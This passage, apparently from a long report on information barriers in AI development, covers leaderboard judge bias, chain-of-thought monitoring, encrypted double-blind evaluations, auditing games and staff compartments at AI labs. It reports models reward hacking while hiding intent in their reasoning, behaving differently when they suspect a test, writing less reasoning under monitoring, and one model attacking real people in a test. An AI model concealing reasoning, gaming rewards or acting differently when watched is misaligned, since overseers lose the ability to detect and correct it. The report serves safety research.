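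GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 51 percent of cases, and Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers in 61 percent. The copy trained on Claude's answers would therefore rank well ahead on a leaderboard judged by Claude and slightly behind on one judged by GPT-4o, although neither company had leaked a question. Each copy had learned one company's preferences from its training data, and those same preferences affected how that company's model scored the answers.

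AI judges may favor their own style more than human experts do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real companies. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They suggest that testers publish their financial ties to developers, and point to the information barriers in finance as a model. To prevent this bias, a barrier would have to keep the people who write training data from also judging models, because their taste would shape both the data and the judgments even if they were banned from sharing questions.

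### The penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

A monitor's judgments can also influence training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually software, rewards or penalizes the results. Models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that are supposed to check their code.

A model that plans to reward hack often describes the plan in its chain of thought. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of another model in training. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers also found that penalizing a model's reasoning during training can teach it to hide its intent and keep hacking. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay about this research, warns that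 a developer who trains on a model's reasoning quickly loses the ability to see what the model is doing.

Google says it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but it once did so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

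During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. An overseer who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training was working. The share of hacks in which the model did not mention the shortcut rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run, there would have been 126 in a similar period at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Incriminating words therefore fell much more than mentioned hacks did. The model may have described its shortcuts more briefly or in more innocent terms.

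Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, because models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on. The evidence also comes from one small run, so the effect on a large model could be weaker or stronger.

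Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident with a model that it did put to use. In April 2026 it reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the software that calculates rewards in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. In both accidents, text reached training because a program received it by mistake, without anybody passing on a secret or wanting the barrier to fail.

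A developer can test this kind of barrier more directly than a bank can test its own. Before training starts, the developer can attach several different chains of thought to the same answer and check that the grader gives the same reward each time. This is almost exactly the comparison in Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, and it takes very little compute.

Passing that test would not rule out every effect on the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can learn to obscure its reasoning even when the penalty depends only on its final answer. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may start leaving it out of its reasoning too. Innocent-looking reasoning also tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so training that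 rewards those answers reinforces the reasoning that preceded them. Drori and colleagues reduced the effect by having separate models write the reasoning and the answer, and by applying the penalty only to the part of the training update that concerned the answer.

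## Tests run blind: the encrypted Gemini pilot and audits for planted objectives

An outside tester that sends questions to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to train on them, even by accident. The tester could instead run the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Each side has a private set *P*, the information it wants to hide, and a required set *R*, the information it needs from the other side. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, the problem exists when both sets overlap:

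*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something the other wants to hide, and testers have usually been the ones to disclose it. One exception is ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues note that its organizers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, because its fully held-out questions would have had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

### The Gemini pilot

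In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

Two organizations tested it separately. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. No model had ever processed them, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within its own working groups. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

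Both tests took place in a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program is running. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip generates a new key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. No software can read the key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

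The proof, called attestation, depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave loads its software, it computes a hash of each layer, a short code that changes if anything in that layer changes. The chip signs the hashes, and each party compares them with the hashes of the software it agreed to. Each party also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

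A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. If the program allowed remote log-ins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and copy the questions. Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash.

### From upload to result

Trask and colleagues illustrate the basic idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and each enter their own balance. The enclave outputs which one is richer, deletes the balances and shuts down.

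Testing a model is harder because some of the code is secret too. Google wants to protect its inference code, the program that runs the model, and a tester may want to hide how it scores answers. In the pilot's design, each side can hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, which includes operations such as adding arrays of numbers and excludes any that could send data over a network. Each side learns that the other's hidden code can't leak its data, without learning what that code calculates.

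PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the uploads and approvals. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the tester prepares the questions and any scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
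4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practice on.
5. Each party uploads its real code and data.
6. Each party reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. After both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

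In the general design, only overall scores leave the enclave. In AVERI's test, the model's encrypted answers also left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers in either test.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, but they took this figure from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that the main burden was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review. They do not report what the pilot cost, how many questions it used or how the model scored, so the pilot is evidence that such a test can be run, but not of how safe the model is.

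The pilot was also small, using one NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these processors just to store its weights, and all the links between them would have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next.

Still, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined and staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic provided GPT-2, an open-source model OpenAI had released in 2019, as a stand-in for its own. The test consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The rehearsal showed that the software worked, but with no secrets at stake, neither side had to decide whether the protection was good enough.

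### What the encryption does not cover

The protection depends on the hardware being secure. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a similar system built on Amazon's cloud, lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves. In a side-channel attack, somebody infers secret data from effects such as timing, much as Lampson's program leaked data through the speed of the machine. Other attackers interfere with the enclave while it is running, or make the processor use one piece of memory under two addresses. Once a flaw is public, testers can use attestation to refuse any machine whose hashes show a vulnerable version, but attestation doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

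The company that runs the machines is in the best position to attack them. Customers normally trust enclaves because the cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to read their data, and it seldom has a reason to. In the pilot, however, Google owned both the cloud and the model under test. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which each party would ideally do for itself.

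Trask and colleagues disclose two other compromises. Some of Google's inference code was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build requires private signing keys. AVERI therefore had good evidence that the enclave was running a fixed set of programs, but weaker evidence of what all of them did.

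AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat deliberately. The pilot protected much better against accidents, which caused the known leaks of monitored reasoning into training. On an ordinary server, a forgotten log file can preserve a test question. In the pilot, the questions did not pass through Google's usual systems in readable form, so a leak would probably have required someone to build a way out of the enclave. Testers who also worry about deliberate cheating could use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

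An enclave can't detect whether a question leaked before the test, so the reserve set was a sensible choice. But people had written and handled those questions, and the barrier around them was confidentiality agreements. An enclave also doesn't limit what the developer learns from scores, which can reveal a lot if the same questions are used repeatedly.

Another gap is that the tested model may not be the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may have a reason to submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about how it works. An enclave could also publish a hash of the weights it received. But this would help users only if the public service could prove that it was running weights with the same hash, which would require running that service in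 enclaves too.

### Auditors who do not know the answer

The Gemini pilot hid the test from the developer, whereas the organizers of an auditing game hide the correct answer from the auditors. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game in which one team trained a hidden objective into a model and four other teams searched for it without knowing what it was.

Hiding the planted objective from auditors matters because people tend to find what they expect. If somebody tells auditors that a model secretly flatters its users, they will probably find flattering answers, since most models produce some. Finding them would show only that the auditors can illustrate a conclusion they were given. If auditors name the planted objective without a hint, their evidence must have come from the model or its training data.

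The organizers of an auditing game know exactly what there was to find, unlike the SEC, which doesn't know how many failed barriers it misses. If auditors found 30 of 40 planted objectives, their estimated chance of detecting an objective of that kind would be 75 percent, with a standard error of about 7 points. A game with one model gives a much rougher estimate, even with four teams, because that model's objective may be unusually easy or hard to find.

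The result also depends on what the auditors can see. Bucknall and colleagues explain that access to a model's internal workings allows more powerful tests than access to its answers alone, and that training data helps auditors interpret what they find. Their example is GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, which seems less impressive to anyone who knows that the training data may have contained many similar drawings. The result of a game in which auditors have the weights and training data is therefore weak evidence of what outsiders could find through a public chatbot.

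Enclaves might eventually let an auditor run code that examines a model's internal activity and receive the findings without seeing the weights. But the developer would have to approve the code first, and would learn something from it about what the auditor was looking for.

Later experiments have replaced human auditors with AI models, which makes it practical to repeat the game many times. The experiments differ in how much the auditor knows at the start. In one task from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the auditor knows that the model has learned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The auditor sees one question and one answer, and has to guess the word. Some auditors also get the output of a tool that extracts words from inside the model. This is a good way to compare tools because everything else stays the same, so any difference in success is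 due to the tool. However, an auditor of a real model would not know that the secret was a word.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with a wider range of hidden behaviors. To generate data for it, the researchers had a model play a fictional model called PRISM-4, which had to display a given quirk in the right context, deny having it, and offer an innocent explanation if users noticed a pattern. Asking such a model directly about its quirks is unlikely to reveal them.

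The auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gets less help. It reads a model's answers to a series of questions and is told only that the model may have one planted behavior. It then has to describe the behavior in its own words or say there is none. This is closer to a real audit, in which there may be nothing to find. However, the auditor is also instructed to commit to the most likely behavior even if the evidence is weak, which could lead it to report planted behaviors in models that have none.

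False accusations matter more outside the laboratory, where hidden objectives are presumably rarer. In an invented example, an auditor flags 90 percent of models that have a hidden objective and 10 percent of those that don't. If half the models in a game have one, 90 percent of the flags are correct. If only one in 100 real models has one, the share of correct flags is

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

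The same auditor would then be wrong about 11 times out of 12. A good record in auditing games is therefore not enough to conclude that a real model has a hidden objective. Researchers also don't know whether objectives that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Models that suspect a test

In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognize when somebody is testing it. An enclave can't prevent that, because the model still has to read the questions that the enclave hides from the developer.

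Current models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of its conduct).

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic has. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, the figure does not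 show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

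The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But it changed only what the model knew about being tested, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of suspicious transcripts. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the attempts without the extra sentence, it might cheat in more than 34 percent of similar cases in ordinary use.

Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but they may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes UK AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Noticing that a task looks artificial probably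 takes little reasoning by comparison. According to the same report, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was reading it.

Instead of keeping a model blind, developers can train it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published guidelines, which allow the model to say it suspects a test but encourage it to act as though the consequences may be real. This is noninterference applied to the model's own beliefs, and testers can check it by running the same task with and without a hint, as peralice did. The hint changed Fable 5.2's behavior more than its predecessor's, though Fable 5.2 cheated less both with and without it.

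A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behavior more than evidence of bad behavior. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believed its targets were simulated.

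## Need-to-know rules among staff at AI companies

A secure enclave can hide a company's model weights from outside testers, but the company's own staff have to work with its secrets every day. To limit what any one of them can give away, the company can divide its information into compartments, each with its own list of people or systems allowed to see it. Under a need-to-know rule, the company adds people to a list only if their task requires that information.

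AI companies publish little about how they apply need-to-know rules to their staff. OpenAI is the best-known case, because insiders have described its rules to reporters and because prosecutors have charged one of its engineers with planting a recorder in a room where its executives meet.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was restricting what employees could learn about each other's projects, a practice known as information tenting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes the newspaper's account, says that only people whom OpenAI had "read into" a project could see its code and data. The people developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

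OpenAI also introduced fingerprint checks at sensitive labs and kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection. It reportedly sped up these changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident.

Under OpenAI's tents, staff at first "either had everything or nothing", one person told the newspaper. The company later began to give people access to the specific information they needed. The tents also made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

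### The shared code repository

Much of OpenAI's work apparently fell outside its need-to-know rules. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, according to five people familiar with its practices (republished by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Anyone at the company who could access the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and in the chat program Slack.

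Employees began complaining to senior managers and the board about security before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

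Both accounts can be true, since a tent may protect the newest training method while the shared repository exposes hundreds of smaller improvements. But OpenAI decides which work counts as most sensitive, and outsiders have little evidence of what it includes. The smaller improvements have also become easier to steal. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

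*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's public forum to its internal repository in less than 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two software flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had connected the repository to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the researchers could reach it too. They proposed one harmless code change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading any source code.

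A need-to-know rule limits the damage from this kind of break-in, though it does not prevent it. An intruder who takes over an account gets only what its owner could see. Plumb notes that a shared repository does not isolate projects from each other the way separate repositories do.

### The recorder in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed the device had been there for about two days. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Security cameras showed an OpenAI engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no authority to enter it or attend meetings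 there. Federal agents arrested the engineer on October 9.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint alleges the engineer had used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and where its executives were. On October 5, the engineer allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly found a second, similar recorder in the engineer's bag.

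Reuters adds that, according to a court filing, the engineer used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The engineer was also in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting for a new AI venture. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say the engineer photographed confidential files and uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox.

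No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The engineer was free on bond by late November, and the defense lawyer "looks forward" to contesting the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

If the allegations are correct, the case exposes two weaknesses of compartments. OpenAI's executives are not confined to one compartment, and their meetings in that room often covered research, product plans and dealings with governments. A recorder there could therefore pick up secrets from many compartments, even if its owner was on none of their access lists.

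Another weakness of need-to-know rules is that a spy can choose a target using information few companies treat as secret, such as calendars, room names and travel plans. An employee who asks an internal AI tool where the executives meet may not be breaking any access rule, and a tool that searches across the company's systems can collect such details much faster than a person could.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed that its security program was working. Finding a hidden recorder within about two days is a good result, but like enforcement cases against brokers, it doesn't show how many other leaks went unnoticed.

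### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security, according to Reuters. OpenAI also told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The five sources had said that OpenAI did not regularly review the environments where it tested models.

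On November 2, OpenAI announced another security drive. Researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses, and OpenAI plans to more than quadruple what it pays outsiders who report critical flaws. These measures should make break-ins like Hacktron's harder. They would do less to stop an employee with a recorder, or one who remembers a training method and takes it to a competitor.

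### What other laboratories have disclosed

Other developers have disclosed more about protecting model weights than about keeping secrets between teams. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights and a rule that a second person must approve some kinds of access. Its policy at the time did not require these controls to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels of security for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

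The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek, in China, has gone further by making employees surrender their passports, and that they can no longer travel freely abroad. These restrictions would make it harder for a foreign company to recruit them, but would not keep one team's secrets from another.

### Why a training method is harder to contain than weights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter. If a company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them. Copying a 10-kilobyte description of a training method at that rate would take a hundredth of a second, and an employee could also explain the method in conversation.

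*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, examines how to protect algorithmic insights, which it defines as new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include model designs, ways of preparing data, fine-tuning methods and tricks for running a model more cheaply. While a company can keep its model weights on a few well-guarded servers, an insight may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, in executives' slides and in the memory of everyone who has worked on it.

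The risk that an insight leaks depends on how simple it is, how many people need it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. Valuable insights are not necessarily harder to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, which is central to the design of most current language models but compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

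Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds. The method is useful only if the thief has enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it. The gains can be large. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The advantage may not last, because competitors often discover the same method themselves.

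### Forty-four routes and twenty experts

The RAND report lists 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which come from an earlier RAND report on weights. The six new ones are:

- questioning employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning secrets from former employees
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
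- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The recorder at OpenAI would be an example of the fifth. A historical example in the report is a listening device that the Soviet Union hid in a wooden seal and gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. American intelligence did not discover it until 1952.

RAND asked 20 experts, partly at a workshop in May 2025, to judge whether attackers of varying ability could feasibly use each route. The researchers combined the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with similar judgments about defenses to find where RAND's proposed security levels were too weak or too strict.

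The experts consistently gave the highest priority to the threat of human intelligence gathering, which covers bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates and careless talk at conferences. They thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or staff who fall for a trick. Tampering with the open-source software that developers rely on also looked feasible for amateurs, but tampering with hardware looked much harder.

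These scores show how many experts consider an attack feasible, not how often it would succeed. Even if 15 of 20 experts say an amateur could trick an employee into revealing a secret, the trick might work only once in a thousand attempts. The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence attacks, but only one expert in AI research. It was therefore better equipped to judge how attackers steal secrets than how much a defense would slow researchers down.

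### The five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used these judgments to build five security levels, each intended to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Secure log-ins, encryption, software that detects intruders |
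| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, access according to a person's role, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
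| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's support | Separate secure buildings, no remote work, government-style vetting, possibly housing on site |

The report illustrates the levels with an imaginary company that has found a way to train models with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, wants to know how well the method works with different mixtures of data.

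In a company without compartments, Dr. Chen asks a colleague on the training team, who pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. She downloads it to her laptop. An attacker can then get the recipe by breaking into any of those people's accounts, and the company cannot tell how many copies exist.

At level 1, the company encrypts and logs the conversation, and Dr. Chen reads the recipe in the training team's repository instead. Every other employee can read it there too, so an attacker still needs only one stolen password to get it.

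At level 2, she cannot open that repository. Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe performs with different data. A hacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe. But only the managers' judgment keeps the full document from her, so a more generous team leader might have sent it.

At level 3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data team's has SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE has to authorize the request. Someone cleared for ALPINE then writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT, the system raises an alert. One alert may mean little, but an employee who kept asking for material from different compartments would look suspicious.

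At level 4, two people from ALPINE must approve the transfer. The company marks Dr. Chen's copy so that it can trace a leak back to her, and her computer restricts any new document she uses the summary in. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files.

At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in their own secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, and the company wipes the device afterwards.

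From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen receives roughly the same summary, without the recipe. The higher levels make the rule harder to get around, but they also make her wait longer, and she would have to repeat the whole procedure to ask a follow-up question. A higher level also doesn't guarantee that the summary is harmless. If the summary reveals that the recipe works badly with one kind of data, an expert might guess what technique it uses. The Brewer-Nash rule's exemption for sanitized information has the same weakness.

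Judging by reports about OpenAI, its shared repository resembled level 1 and its tents came closer to level 3. The recorder would have been a problem even at level 3, which is meant to stop insiders. That level calls for companies to secure the ports on their equipment. This might have prevented someone from plugging a recorder into a television, but it would not stop a battery-powered one, which needs no port. Outside devices are not banned from secure research areas until level 4.

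Nobody has published data on how often secrets leak at each level, so the levels are informed guesses about which defenses would be enough. RAND is accordingly cautious about level 5, writing only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

### How much a smaller group helps

A simple calculation shows why companies try to keep groups small. Suppose each of *n* people who know a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that each person's behavior is independent of the others'. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

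1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.5 percent, an invented figure, the chance over one year is about 63 percent for 200 people and 10 percent for 20. For the group of 20, the chance falls to about 5 percent if the secret is worth stealing for only six months and rises to 39 percent if it is worth stealing for five years.

Dividing a company into compartments reduces how much a leak reveals, but not the chance of a leak. If 200 people work in ten groups of 20, and each group has its own secret, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 63 percent, but a leak reveals one secret instead of all ten. On average the company loses about one secret a year, compared with more than six if everyone knows all ten and any leaker reveals them all.

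Real leaks are not independent, which can greatly reduce the benefit of a small group. A common cause, such as a dispute that drives a whole team to a competitor, may lead several people to leak. In the extreme case, either everybody leaks in a given year or nobody does. The chance of a leak is then 0.5 percent for both 20 people and 200, so a smaller group would not help.

A break-in to a shared system can also expose the secret, even if no member of the group does anything wrong. If the chance of this is 5 percent a year, the total risk rises from about 10 to 14 percent for the group of 20, but only from 63 to 65 percent for the group of 200. A smaller group's safety therefore depends more on the systems it uses.

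When only 20 people know a secret, a foreign intelligence service can concentrate on them, which makes each more likely to leak. If this raises *p* to 2 percent, the group's risk is 33 percent, which is still lower than 63 percent but much higher than 10 percent.

The true *n* may be larger than the number of people on the official list. Executives who discuss the project and administrators who maintain its servers know some of the secret or could find it out. SEC inspectors found that some brokers failed to monitor these groups.

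### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback is slower work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. The RAND report predicts that level 3 will noticeably restrict daily work, and that levels 4 and 5 will change how a company operates. Its experts mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and necessary against strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense.

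Whether need-to-know rules are worth the delay they cause depends partly on how long a leak would help a competitor. Suppose the rules slow a company's research by 10 percent, which puts it 1.2 months behind after a year, but cut the chance of a leak from 63 to 10 percent. If a leak would bring a rival forward by eight months, the rules prevent an average of just over four months of rival progress, far more than the company loses. If the rival would have discovered the method two months later anyway, the rules prevent only about 1.1 months, slightly less than the company loses.

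These figures are invented, but they support the report's advice to protect insights selectively. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not argue that every company needs level 5 or that secrecy is always good for society. Some methods may do more good if everyone can use them.

Compartments can also lead to duplicated work. If three teams have the same bad idea, they may all spend weeks testing it because none of them can see that another has already failed. Strict secrecy makes this likely, since a company has good reason to hide failures too. Knowing what doesn't work would save a competitor time and money. A coordinator who can see all the projects could warn the later teams without explaining the details, but that gives one more person access to everything. Secrecy may also make hiring harder. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported that relatively open research practices help OpenAI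 and Anthropic recruit staff and encourage creative work.

A more serious problem arises when safety staff cannot see what they are supposed to check. Somebody who reviews the training code might notice a mistake like the ones that exposed models' reasoning to graders at Google and Anthropic. If safety staff have no access to the code, only the team that made the mistake can catch it. Other employees may not know enough to ask questions, and may not dare to if they have seen colleagues dismissed over confidentiality.

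The usual reply is that a company can give its safety staff access to every project. With *p* still at 0.5 percent, adding five reviewers to a group of 20 raises the yearly chance of a leak only from about 10 to 12 percent, which seems a small added risk for an independent check. But if the same five people review all ten groups, there is a 2.5 percent chance each year that one of them leaks, and that person could reveal all ten secrets.

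Level 5 rules out this arrangement for the most sensitive compartments, because nobody may have access to more than one of them at a time. Each compartment would need its own reviewers, who could check one project thoroughly but could not compare it with the others. If several teams made the same mistake, it would be harder to recognize as a common problem.

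## Removing or isolating knowledge inside a model

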